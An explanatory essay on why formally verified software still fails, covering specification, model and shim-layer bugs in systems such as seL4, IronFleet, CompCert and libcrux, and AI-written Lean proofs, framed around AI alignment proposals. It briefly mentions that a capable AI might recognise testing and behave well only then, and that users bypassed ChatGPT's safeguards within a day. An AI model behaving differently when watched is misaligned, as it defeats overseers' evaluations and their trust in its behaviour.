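# Why theoretical solutions in computer science often fail in practice, and what that means for AI alignment proposals

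## What does it mean to solve a problem in theory?

Theoretical computer science studies computation by mathematical proof. A researcher describes a program, a cipher or an auction in exact terms and then proves something about that description, for instance that the program never divides by zero, or that anyone who breaks the cipher could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard. If the proof succeeds, people in the field call the problem solved.

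Problems solved in theory have a mixed record in practice. Programs that were proved correct have had bugs, attackers have broken encryption schemes that were proved secure, and economists have designed optimal auctions that almost nobody runs. Other ideas that started as theorems are now used in every phone. The difference between these outcomes matters to people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. A method for doing this is called an alignment proposal, and for some of the more ambitious proposals, researchers have proved a theorem or hope to prove one.

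A theorem about a system has the form "if the system is like this, and if these premises hold, then it will behave like that". The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the conditions. Somebody still has to check whether a particular machine meets those conditions, which can be a lot of work. Dijkstra (1969), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, an early and influential case for proving programs correct, remarked that a theorem with ten pages of conditions is hardly a convenient tool, because its user has to verify all ten pages every time.

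### The parts of a guarantee

A good list of what such a conditional statement contains comes from cryptography, and from two of its critics. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, look back on fifteen years of papers in which they picked apart published security proofs. They count four components and, "ideally", a fifth:

1. A description of the system, precise enough to include how it chooses its keys and which checks it performs on the messages it receives.
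2. Definitions of success and of the adversary: what the attacker wants, how the attacker can interact with the system, and how much computing power the attacker has.
3. Assumptions, which are premises that the author states and does not prove. "Factoring large numbers is hard" is a typical one.
4. The proof, which shows that if the adversary succeeds, at least one of the assumptions must be false.
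5. The interpretation, meaning what the author tells the person who is going to use the system. It should promise exactly what the theorem supports.

The list applies to other fields with little change. When there is no attacker, the worst case usually takes the attacker's place. This is the input on which the system performs worst, so a guarantee that covers it also covers every other input.

The interpretation contains no mathematics, and it is the only part that most users ever see. Koblitz and Menezes think the word "proof" does damage here. Outsiders associate it with complete certainty, and also with something so technical that only specialists could question it, when in cryptography its meaning is "conditional and contingent". They would rather call the thing an argument. They don't want to abolish it, though. Writing a proof forces the designers of a system to be precise, and a correct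 one rules out whole classes of attack, so that testers can spend their time on the classes that remain. (So can attackers, who also get to read the theorem.)

### Bubble sort is optimal

In 1956 Howard Demuth finished a doctoral thesis at Stanford on sorting records by machine. Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, a standard reference on algorithms, thought it was perhaps the first publication to deal in any detail with computational complexity, the study of how much time or memory solving a problem requires. Demuth proved that bubble sort, which runs through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, is optimal in a certain sense. This sounds absurd to a programmer, because textbooks mostly mention bubble sort as an example of what to avoid.

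This sense of solving a problem involves an unusual machine, which keeps N records on a disk that turns in only one direction and has a register that holds one record. At the start of each turn, the machine picks up the first record. At each later record, it either puts down the one it is holding and picks up the new one, or keeps the one it has and moves the new one a place towards the front, into the vacant slot. At the end of the turn, it puts the record it is holding in the last place. The analysis counts only turns of the disk, not comparisons or moves.

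In the proof, k is the number of larger records in front of a given record. All k of them have to get behind it before the list is in order. Only one record, the one in the register, can get past it in each turn, so any method needs at least as many turns as the largest k in the list. Bubble sort always keeps the larger of two records in the register, so when it reaches a record with larger ones in front, it is holding the largest of them and carries that one past. Every k above zero therefore falls by exactly one per turn, and bubble sort finishes in as many turns as the largest k. The lists 2 3 4 5 1 and 5 4 3 2 1 both take four turns because the 1 starts with four larger numbers ahead of it.

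This example has all five parts of a guarantee. The description is the disk and the register. Success means sorting the list in the fewest possible turns, whatever its starting order. The assumption is that only turns take time. The proof is the paragraph above, and the correct interpretation is that anyone with such a machine should use bubble sort on it.

Almost nobody owns the kind of machine on which bubble sort is optimal. An ordinary computer can fetch any record directly, and each comparison takes time. To sort a million records that start in reverse order, bubble sort makes about half a trillion comparisons, while merge sort, a standard method that sorts small groups and then merges them, needs no more than about 20 million. Knuth explained the mismatch in 1973, in the answer to an exercise, where he wrote that "optimality results are often heavily dependent on the abstract model"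 and that people must apply them wisely.

Demuth made no mistake, and the question was reasonable, since many computers of the 1950s kept their data on rotating drums. *Electronic Data Sorting* (Demuth, 1985) later described the aim of the research as sorting quickly on electronic equipment of reasonable cost. Knuth didn't conclude that theory is a waste of time. In the lecture *Theory and Practice*, Knuth said the two come together more in computer science than in any other field, and described using each to inform the other.

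### What a proof leaves to trust

A program's specification defines success by stating exactly what the program must do, and a proof of correctness shows that the program meets it. "Sorts the list" is too vague to be a specification. A usable one requires the output to be in ascending order and to contain the same records as the input, because a program that ignores its input and prints 1 2 3 would satisfy the first requirement.

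Proofs about real programs are long and dull, and people make mistakes in them. So researchers write them in a formal language and give them to a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. A small core of the software, called the kernel, does this checking. The rest can be complex and buggy, because the kernel checks whatever it produces.

The manual for Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem statement means. Checking the proof settles only the first question. The manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks, ending with one suitable for proofs by someone who is actively trying to cheat. Even that check assumes that the logic is sound, that the checkers don't all share the same bug, and that the person who wrote down the theorem wrote what they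 meant.

A proof about a program holds only if other things, which nobody has proved, are also right. Together, these are usually called the trusted computing base, and its size depends on the claim. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how Lean checks proofs, a statement about a program written in Lean requires trust only in the kernel. Extending the statement to the compiled program, which the processor executes, requires trusting the compiler too.

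seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is a real list of this kind. seL4 is a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system, and its developers proved that its code follows its specification. They assume that about 340 lines of assembly code on one family of processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, and that the hardware works as their formal model predicts. Their proof that secrets do not leak also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information could escape, which the developers acknowledge is not true. For example, the proof leaves out timing, so it does not rule out a program learning a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

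The seL4 developers don't regard the list as an embarrassment, because anyone who wants to trust the system can now examine a few specific items instead of many thousands of lines of code. This seems right, since other people can check an assumption once it is written down. The trouble comes from assumptions so natural that nobody thinks to list them. Dijkstra admitted to a mistake of this kind. While implementing the programming language ALGOL 60, he and his colleagues decided that the computer should treat two numbers as equal even when they differed in the last digit, because rounding made an exact match so unlikely. The change was well meant but nearly useless, because a programmer who knew that a = b and b = c could no longer conclude that a = c. Proofs use this step all the time, and any proof that did no longer applied to their machine. They soon reversed the decision.

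### Six gaps

A proven guarantee can fail in practice in several ways. Suppose a hospital buys a pill dispenser with a proof that it never gives a patient more than four pills in a day.

| Gap | What has gone wrong | The dispenser |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gap | The property proved is not the property wanted | It gives out four pills of the wrong drug |
| Model gap | The theorem's picture of the world leaves out something that matters | The model contains no power cuts, and a power cut resets the day's count |
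| Assumption gap | A premise that people believed without proof turns out to be false | The designers assumed that pills never stick together, and some do |
| Implementation gap | The thing deployed differs from the thing the proof is about | The hospital installs last year's software, and the proof is about this year's |
| Cost gap | The guarantee is true but too expensive, or too weak, at the sizes people use | The machine checks so much before each pill that the morning round ends at night |
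| Adoption gap | The people who would have to use the solution misuse it, misunderstand it or decline it | Nurses find the log-in tedious and wedge the drawer open |

A single failure can involve several of these. If the power fails, the count resets and a patient gets eight pills, that is a model gap. It is also an implementation gap if the manual required a backup battery and the hospital never fitted one. Adoption is involved too if a nurse noticed the extra pills but trusted the machine because its label read "mathematically proved safe". Bubble sort has at least two gaps for the modern programmer, who has a different machine from Demuth's (model) and wants to save time, not turns of a disk (specification).

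The boundary is somewhat blurry. If the designers had listed "the power never fails" as a premise, the power cut would count as an assumption gap. The distinction is still worth keeping because the remedies differ. A written premise needs testing, whereas noticing a missing one takes imagination or experience of hospitals.

### Why people want proofs about AI

The classic reason to attempt a proof despite these risks is that the alternative, testing, covers very little. Dijkstra worked this out for a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. There are 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, each takes some tens of microseconds, and trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can only try a sample, which can reveal a bug but can't show that there are none. A proof that uses the circuit's structure covers all 2<sup>54</sup> cases at once. Testing is even less adequate for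 large programs, because each component has to be almost certainly correct. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability roughly p<sup>N</sup>, so a thousand components that are each 99.9% certain give a program with about a 37% chance of being right. de Moura (2026), the creator of the Lean language, drew the same contrast between testing and proof in the talk *Lean* ("Not tested. Proved. For every possible input."), when describing a data-compression program that an AI had rewritten and then proved correct.

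Sampling looks even weaker as a way to test AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. The paper also says that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without trouble probably fails less than once per million miles, but only if conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. (Even in unchanged conditions, the evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has about a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.) A capable AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then.

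Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers of powerful systems to supply a quantitative guarantee that the system meets a safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. The strongest form is a proof that covers all inputs. They draw a comparison with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, although bridge builders also use load tests and wide safety margins, and a river is not an adversary searching for weak points in the design. The idea has support beyond this group. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes "guaranteed safety by design" among its research areas, and notes that a guarantee could cover only some modules of a system.

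The security researchers Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot, whom Koblitz and Menezes quote with approval, grant that no amount of testing can show that an attack is impossible. They reply that formal reasoning can't show it either, because a proof guarantees something about a mathematical system and people use real ones. What matters is how much of the proved property still holds in the real system. On this view, a proof covers every case that meets its premises, but no others. Testing covers only a handful of cases, but it's done on the actual machine, so a week's trial on a real ward might well have included a power cut.

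## What goes wrong in software that has been proved correct?

Researchers can measure how much of a proved property holds in the real system. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three programs that came with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and found 16.

All three programs are distributed systems, in which several computers hold copies of the same data so that the service keeps running when one of them crashes. The computers have to agree on the order of events even though messages between them can get lost, arrive twice or arrive out of order. To do this they follow a set of rules called a protocol, which programmers often implement wrongly. IronFleet implements Multi-Paxos and Verdi implements Raft, two famous protocols that aim to make the group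 look like a single machine to its users. Chapar stores data with a weaker guarantee called causal consistency. For example, if someone uploads a photo and then posts about it, anyone who can see the post can also see the photo.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the protocols and found none. Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the ordinary code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that check the proofs.

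### Half a request and half a million entries

A proof about a server includes a description of the server's environment, such as what happens when the server reads from the network or writes to a file. The shim layer has to make that description true, but nobody has proved that it does.

Verdi's server receives requests through TCP, the standard way to send a stream of data over the internet. A program reads from the stream by calling recv, which returns whatever has arrived so far. Verdi's developers wrote the shim as if one call always returned one whole request. When only part of a request had arrived, the server tried to decode that part and crashed. Short requests usually arrive in one piece, so a casual test would not have revealed the bug. The fix is to keep collecting data until the request is complete. The proof didn't rule out this bug because requests in its model always arrive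 whole.

Another crash in Verdi began in code that a tool had generated from a proved function. A server that has been offline asks the group's leader for the log entries it missed, and this function makes the list. It takes one entry and then calls itself to handle the rest. Each unfinished call uses a little of a memory area called the stack, and with more than 500,000 missing entries, the stack overflowed and the leader crashed. The function is mathematically correct for lists of any length, but the proof doesn't model memory, so it can't rule out running out of it. The returning server could go on to crash each of the other servers in turn, even though the group exists to survive crashes.

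Fonseca and colleagues assign this bug to the shim layer because the stack belongs to the software that runs the program. A stricter reader could call it a bug in proved code. Either way, it's a clear gap in the model, and their testing tools could not detect it.

Most of the other shim bugs also came from assuming that a network or a disk was more reliable than it is. Verdi's shim erased the old copy of the server's state before the new copy was safely on the disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost the data. Chapar's servers exchanged updates through UDP, which is simpler than TCP but may drop or duplicate messages, and a duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that causal consistency holds if the communication has the properties stated in their model, but UDP doesn't have those properties.

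Nine of the 11 shim bugs made a server crash or hang. Fonseca and colleagues found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components. Its developers had also proved that every message fits into a network packet.

### Seven lines that nobody missed

The specification for IronFleet's counter server didn't require it to detect duplicate requests. If a client asks the server to add 1 and the reply gets lost, the client will probably send the request again. The server had code to avoid adding 1 a second time. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch that code off, and the server still passed verification even though it could now count some requests twice. They also proved that the specification allowed a single request to take the counter to any value.

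IronFleet's developers didn't accept that this was a bug. They had known about the omission, their understanding of linearizability (the formal name for looking like a single machine) did not include duplicate detection, and the application running on the server could handle duplicates itself. They did add a comment to the source code to make this clear. The two sides agree on what the theorem states and disagree only about what its users would expect. Fonseca and colleagues argue that applications generally rely on this kind of server to execute each request exactly once. They also admit that the omission wasn't obvious to them at first, which seems like a good reason to take their side.

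The specification bug in Chapar was simpler. A test program was supposed to check that a user who could see a post could also see the photo, but it checked for the post twice. The second check ran only if the first had found the post, so it could never fail.

The bugs in the verification tools are in principle the most alarming, since they could make the tools approve any program. IronFleet's package included a 64-bit build of the prover, the program that does the actual reasoning, but 32-bit supporting files, so the prover couldn't start. A separate build tool read the output only as far as the verifier's error count and missed the next line, which reported that the prover had failed. Together, these two bugs made every program pass, including one that asserted something false. A third bug had a similar effect if the user interrupted the verifier halfway. All three were in the software around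 the prover, and Fonseca and colleagues found no mistakes in the reasoning itself.

### Testing what a proof leaves out

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a toolkit called PK, which leaves the proved code alone and tests everything that touches it.

To test the shim, PK replaces the proved program with small test programs that check whether messages and saved logs come through intact. Another component creates the worst conditions the operating system's rules allow, by duplicating and reordering packets, cutting disk writes short and returning errors for no reason. PK also tests whether the verifier fails when given programs and conditions that should make it fail.

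The tool tests specifications through negative testing, which automates the seven-line trick. It deliberately breaks the program, for instance by deleting a statement or changing part of a condition, and then reruns the verifier. If the broken program still passes, the specification didn't require whatever the tool removed, and a developer has to decide whether it should have. This can take a lot of computing, because the tool makes its changes at random and the verifier has to run after each attempt. The tool needed 18 attempts on average to rediscover the missing requirement in IronFleet when the researchers pointed it at one function, and 8,015 when they pointed it at another.

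PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the photo check that could never fail, and the interrupted verifier. The figure slightly overstates how well PK works, since the researchers built the toolkit after finding the bugs and knew what it had to catch. It is unclear how well it would do on a fourth system.

It is also hard to find a fair comparison for the 16 bugs. Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four distributed systems without proofs, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra, which many companies use. They counted 555 bugs, including 12 in the protocols, with at least one protocol bug in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because these systems are much larger products with far more users to report problems, while IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar are research prototypes. Still, none of the 16 bugs in the verified systems were in the protocols,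 which suggests that the proofs may have helped prevent protocol bugs.

### Six years of computing against one compiler

Compilers allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can run the same tests on proved and unproved ones. A compiler translates the code people write into the instructions a processor executes, and nearly every proof about a C program relies on one. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) spent three years testing 11 compilers with a tool called Csmith.

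Csmith writes random C programs that do arithmetic and print a number. The researchers compile each program with several compilers and run the results. If the numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, usually one in the minority. It is difficult to write random programs that have only one correct answer. The C standard lists 191 situations, such as letting a signed number overflow, in which a program has no defined meaning and the compiler may do anything, so Csmith has to avoid them all.

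Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several that people routinely use for safety-critical equipment, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that large parts of it preserve the meaning of the program being compiled. Its first bug appeared in a function that checks whether −1 is less than or equal to a number that is always 0 or 1. This is true, but CompCert evaluated it as false because it treated the numbers as unsigned, which turns −1 into a huge positive number. This mistake and five similar ones were in the unproved front end, the part of CompCert that reads the program. Two further bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a number, but the description left out this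 limit, so CompCert could produce an instruction containing −44,432, which doesn't fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, caught this mistake.

The researchers were mainly looking for bugs in the middle of each compiler, where it rearranges a program to make it faster. They found none in this part of CompCert, which the proofs cover, after about six years of processor time, but they found some in every other compiler they tested. CompCert's main developer responded to their reports by extending the proofs to some of the front end. By early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong translations.

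This is about as strong as evidence from testing gets, because the same tool looked for the same kind of bug in both groups and was good at finding them. However, Csmith at the time could not generate programs with fractional numbers, text or recursion, among other things, so it would have missed bugs that only such programs reveal. Yang and colleagues took the result as an argument for developing compilers together with their proofs, and they also concluded that verified compilers still need testing.

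### The libcrux dispute

IronFleet and the other systems discussed with it were prototypes. People argue more heatedly about what a proof covers when a company sells the software, as they did in a 2026 dispute over libcrux. The company Cryspen developed this library of cryptographic code and advertised it as formally verified. It includes ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both are recent standards meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

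In November 2025, the engineer Filippo Valsorda noticed that Cryspen's libcrux library generated different ML-DSA keys from the same input on two kinds of computer. Some processors lack an instruction that libcrux uses, and the substitute code for those processors, which had not been proved correct, contained a mistake. According to GitLab's *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025), the mistake caused incorrect shared secrets and invalid signatures. Cryspen corrected it in the next version.

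On 5 February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer at the firm Symbolic Software, published four more problems. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) also accused Cryspen of having fixed the November bug without announcing it. (Both firms make their living from cryptography and verification, so neither is a disinterested party.)

One of the four is a good example of a bug in unproved code. When two parties encrypt many messages with the same key, each message needs a new number called a nonce. If two messages share a nonce, someone who intercepts both can, with some popular ciphers, combine them to cancel out the encryption, leaving a mixture of the two texts. Cryspen's companion library hpke-rs derived its nonces from a counter. The relevant standard requires a check that the counter has not reached 2<sup>96</sup> − 1. hpke-rs included a check, but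 its counter had only 32 bits and could not go past about 4.3 billion, so the check could never trigger. After that many messages, test versions of the program would stop with an error, but the versions people use would silently return the counter to zero and repeat nonces. The fix took one line. Few applications send 4.3 billion messages with one key, so the danger was remote for most users.

By Kobeissi's account, Cryspen closed the proposed corrections, blocked Symbolic Software's account, and four days later adopted the corrections under its chief executive's name.

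Cryspen's chief research scientist responded on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). Bhargavan wrote that proofs had never covered all of libcrux, that the library was still in pre-release, and that its unproved parts need review and testing like any other code. Cryspen had started to revise its documentation to make this clearer.

Bhargavan's main evidence was HACL*, an older library by some of the same people that is part of Firefox and Linux. HACL* has 245,000 lines of F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs, which a compiler turned into 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. A further 1,800 lines of C have no proof. In nine years of use, the developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the unproved lines, which make up little more than 1% of the shipped code. About libcrux, Bhargavan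 wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" and expressed interest in hearing of any.

Later that day Cryspen published a security advisory, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), that credited Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems. Kobeissi also took up the invitation. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which the firm dates to 12 February as well, describes three mistakes in the specification and proofs of ML-KEM. (The title has "CE Labs" because, as Cryspen's *Announcing CE Labs* (2026) explains, the company moved its cryptographic engineering into a new firm of that name in June.)

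### A wrong number in the specification

One of these mistakes is easy to follow with a little arithmetic. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and saves space by squeezing them into a smaller number of bits, d. To squeeze a number, the program multiplies it by 2<sup>d</sup>, divides by 3,329 and rounds. To restore a squeezed number y, it does the reverse:

restored value = y × 3,329 / 2<sup>d</sup>, rounded to the nearest whole number

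Computers round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder. The divisor in the squeezing step is 3,329, so the program should add 1,664. In the restoring step the divisor is 2<sup>d</sup>, so it should add half of that. The specification in libcrux added 1,664 in both steps. With d = 1, a squeezed 0 should come back as 0, but the specification gives 1,664 / 2 = 832.

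The specification was wrong for every input at four of the five values of d that ML-KEM uses. At the fifth, where d is 11, it was right for about 69% of inputs, because the 1,664 it added is close enough to the correct number, 1,024. Kobeissi slightly exaggerated in writing that it was wrong for every input at all five values.

The program used the correct formula, so a real attempt to prove that it matched the specification would have failed and exposed the mistake. But the build system had a list of modules whose proofs it accepted without checking, and the module with this proof was on the list. The project's documentation still marked the module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it, but Kobeissi searched the project and found nothing that ever turned on checking for its slowest proofs.

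Whether Bhargavan's sentence about the verified code was true depends on what "verified" means. These three mistakes don't contradict it if "verified" means that a computer has checked the code's proof, but they do if it means that Cryspen's own documentation listed the code as verified, which is how most readers would take it. None of the three made the running program compute anything wrong, so they are better evidence about how Cryspen kept track of its proofs than about the value of proving code correct.

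The next finding is harder to explain in this way. Kobeissi published Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in CE Labs' libcrux* (2026) on 17 February and updated it two days later to report a mistake in the description of processor instructions that the ML-DSA proofs use. A function that should multiply x by y multiplies x by x. Running all the proofs wouldn't have revealed this, because the checker accepts the rules about the function as axioms, without proof, and never compares them with the function's definition. The rules do describe correct multiplication, so the practical damage may have been smaller than Kobeissi suggests, but the process wouldn't have stopped a more harmful mistake in the same place.

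The same post reported two bugs in the code that decides whether an ML-DSA signature is valid. The proofs covered ML-DSA's low-level arithmetic but not the top-level code for signing and verifying. One bug was another check that could never fail. In the smallest version of the scheme, the numbers in a signature must stay below 130,994, but libcrux checked only that they were below 262,066, and the format can't hold anything above 131,072. Cryspen corrected both bugs on 4 March and credited Kobeissi.

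Libcrux did better in tests over the following months. On 23 March Symbolic Software (2026) published tests of 15 widely used post-quantum implementations, which found no security vulnerabilities in any of them, and libcrux passed. In April the blogger bshastry compared libcrux's ML-KEM code with two other libraries 77.7 million times and found no differences in the results, although the tests ran only around 60% of the lines in libcrux's ML-KEM files. Another bug turned up in May. PT Security's *PT-2026-41337 · Crates.Io · Libcrux-Ml-Dsa* (2026) describes a mistake in a fast version of the signature check, which could accept an invalid signature if the attacker had also created the key.

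Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026) counts thirteen vulnerabilities, nine in unproved code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi uses the title to name the difference between what a project claims to have verified and what it has verified. Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in a verified library from Amazon, though that library has clearer documentation and its proofs run automatically. *Understanding Formal Verification* (2026), a talk at the ICMC cryptography conference in April, described a project used by Amazon's library in which the chosen verification method had missed certain integer overflows.

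The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Both think verification is valuable, expect most bugs to be in the unproved parts, and want projects to state exactly which parts those are. Kobeissi's strongest complaint is that Cryspen had not done this well enough before February, and Cryspen more or less concedes this in its revised documentation.

### Why the bugs gather at the edge

In all of these cases, proofs removed most of the bugs they targeted, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in the specifications and the code around the proof. This pattern could partly reflect where people looked. Kobeissi focused on the boundary between proved and unproved code. But Fonseca and colleagues spent months on the protocols, and Yang and colleagues designed Csmith to test the middle of a compiler, so bugs in those parts had a good chance of being found.

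Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. A proved component can violate its specification only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier, so that one hides the other. In the unproved shim, a single mistake is enough to cause a bug. The same reasoning explains why the wrong 1,664 lasted from August 2024 until February 2026. It didn't match the code, so a comparison would have exposed it at once, but the comparison never ran.

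Redundancy doesn't help with a requirement that everyone forgot, like IronFleet's duplicates, or a limit that the model can't express, like Verdi's stack. More proofs of the same kind would not have found either problem, but they could have found many of the others. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that verified communication code would have prevented about half of the shim bugs, and CompCert improved when its developer verified more of the compiler.

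However, moving the boundary usually adds new things to trust. Cryspen, for example, uses a tool called hax to translate Rust code into F* before proving anything about the code, and *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports several ways the translation can differ from the original. One way to avoid this is to prove things about the finished machine code, which leaves no translator or compiler to trust. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues did this in November for important parts of Signal, with AI agents writing the proofs (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). Their 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that describe the processor and define "secure", and people still have to check that those lines are right.

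## Why is so little software proved correct, and what changes when AI writes the proofs?

Nobody would have written 6.5 million lines of proof about a messaging app by hand. The original proof of the seL4 microkernel, which had 8,700 lines of C, was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) calculates that each line of code took 23 lines of proof and half a working day, and guesses that only a few hundred people know how to write such proofs.

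Kleppmann argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them. Users bear most of the cost of bugs, so a developer has little reason to pay for a proof even when it would be worthwhile overall.

The work doesn't end with the first proof, because a proof applies to one exact version of a program, and many companies now release new versions every day. A proof about a kernel typically shows that every operation preserves certain facts, called invariants, such as that no two programs own the same piece of memory. Each operation's proof relies on the invariants being true when the operation starts. If a new feature changes an invariant, someone has to prove again that every operation preserves it, including operations whose code hasn't changed.

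Updating a proof after a program changes takes less work than writing the first one. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the seL4 team added a large feature, proving it took less than 10% of the original effort. The original effort was 20 person-years, so this could still mean nearly two person-years. The developers of iFACTS, a set of tools for British air-traffic controllers, can recheck a small change in seconds, while a full run takes three hours. They mostly proved that the program never crashes from errors such as dividing by zero, and software found nearly 99% of the roughly 153,000 small proofs this required. seL4's developers proved much more about their program and had to do far more of the work themselves.

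### The verified systems that people deployed

Huang and colleagues looked for formally verified software in actual use. They started with 65 candidates, kept 32, and could confirm that 21 of these were still active. CoCon, a website for running academic conferences, took three person-months to verify, while the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency took 250 person-years. At least six of the systems needed less than one person-year, so the effort seL4 required is not typical.

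Even so, Huang and colleagues conclude that cost is the main obstacle, largely because each project needs at least one expert in verification. Seven teams thought an average developer would find their methods difficult. Twenty-two had to rely on some unverified parts, and 14 reported performance problems, such as programs that ran more slowly than unverified rivals. One likely reason is that the fastest algorithms are often the hardest to prove correct, so teams choose simpler ones. But the developers of HACL*, the cryptographic library in Firefox, used proofs to check a risky optimisation, and their version of one algorithm became about 2.2% faster than the previous record holder. Four other teams measured a fall in development costs after introducing verification.

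Some verified systems failed for reasons unrelated to their proofs. ExpressOS, a kernel for Android-style phones, has seven proved security properties. Its developers found that its design prevents 364 of the 383 known vulnerabilities they examined, and web pages take only 16% longer to load on average. Users didn't adopt it, mainly because it wasn't compatible enough with existing software. Many other candidates were research projects that their makers abandoned soon after finishing them. The survey probably makes verification look more successful than it is, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, because people seldom publish papers about verification projects that didn't work.

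### An AI proves a compression library

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, asked the AI model Claude to convert zlib, a C compression library used by many programs, to Lean. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes the result, lean-zip. Claude first wrote a readable version in Lean and ran it against zlib's existing tests. It then stated and proved theorems about the program, and later began a faster version that it was to prove equivalent to the first.

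The main theorem is that if you take any data smaller than one gigabyte, compress it at any level and decompress the result, you get the original data back. de Moura gives no count of hours but describes the human guidance as minimal, and Claude had no special training in proving theorems. (Some accounts credit ten agents. That number probably comes from another experiment, which de Moura (2026), in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, reported in March. Ten agents spent a weekend building a small programming language and proving 52 theorems about it, and de Moura wrote none of the code.)

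Claude's proof used a budget of steps, known as fuel, to show that the program always stops. The one-gigabyte size limit guaranteed that the budget was large enough; compression itself doesn't become unsafe at that size. By June, the Lean FRO (2026) was presenting a version in which the user chooses a limit on the output instead.

A program that compresses nothing would also satisfy this theorem, because the original data comes back if both functions return their input unchanged. The theorem also doesn't cover files produced by another program or an attacker. The ordinary tests and the other theorems have to cover these cases.

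The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a thorough attempt in April to break lean-zip. Its author, Kiran Gopinathan, removed the theorems and documentation so that another Claude agent would not know about the proofs, then told it to look for bugs. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs and watching for crashes. It made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, which is remarkable given how many such errors C programs of this kind have had.

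It did find two bugs outside the proved code, which is where the bugs in IronFleet and libcrux also tended to be. One was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. A 64-bit integer can't exceed 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, so if n is already that number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and reads a file into them, continuing past the end of the reserved memory. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to then.

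The other bug was in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser, which no theorem covered. The parser reads the size of the data from the file's header and tries to allocate that much memory without checking that the file is that long. A tiny file whose header gives a size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program.

The clean result for the application code is partly evidence for Lean as a programming language. Ordinary Lean code checks that a program stays inside its own memory, whether or not the code is proved correct, and the unproved parser also had no memory error of its own. Fuzzing for crashes also can't show whether the decompressed data is correct, which is the subject of the main theorem.

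### Three false proofs

When people write a proof by hand, they usually understand it, and a colleague may read it. An AI's proof that a compression library is correct may go unread, so the proof checker has to catch any errors. Kleppmann thinks this is fine because if an AI makes up nonsense, the checker rejects it and the AI tries again. In December 2025 Kleppmann wrote that the checker is a small, verified program and that getting an invalid proof past it is "virtually impossible".

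In July 2026, people got Lean to accept false proofs twice within a week. Both were proofs of False, the statement that is never true. In Lean, as in ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so a checker that accepts a proof of False can be made to accept a proof of any statement.

Patrick Hulin found the first bug with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's kernel did not check certain definitions for undefined variables. To exploit this, an attacker needed a malicious metaprogram. Metaprograms run inside Lean while it processes a file, and honest users write them to automate proofs. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, a malicious metaprogram could already get a bad proof accepted in cruder ways. The remedy is to export the proof and check it separately. A tool called comparator does this and also confirms that the theorem is the one the user asked for.

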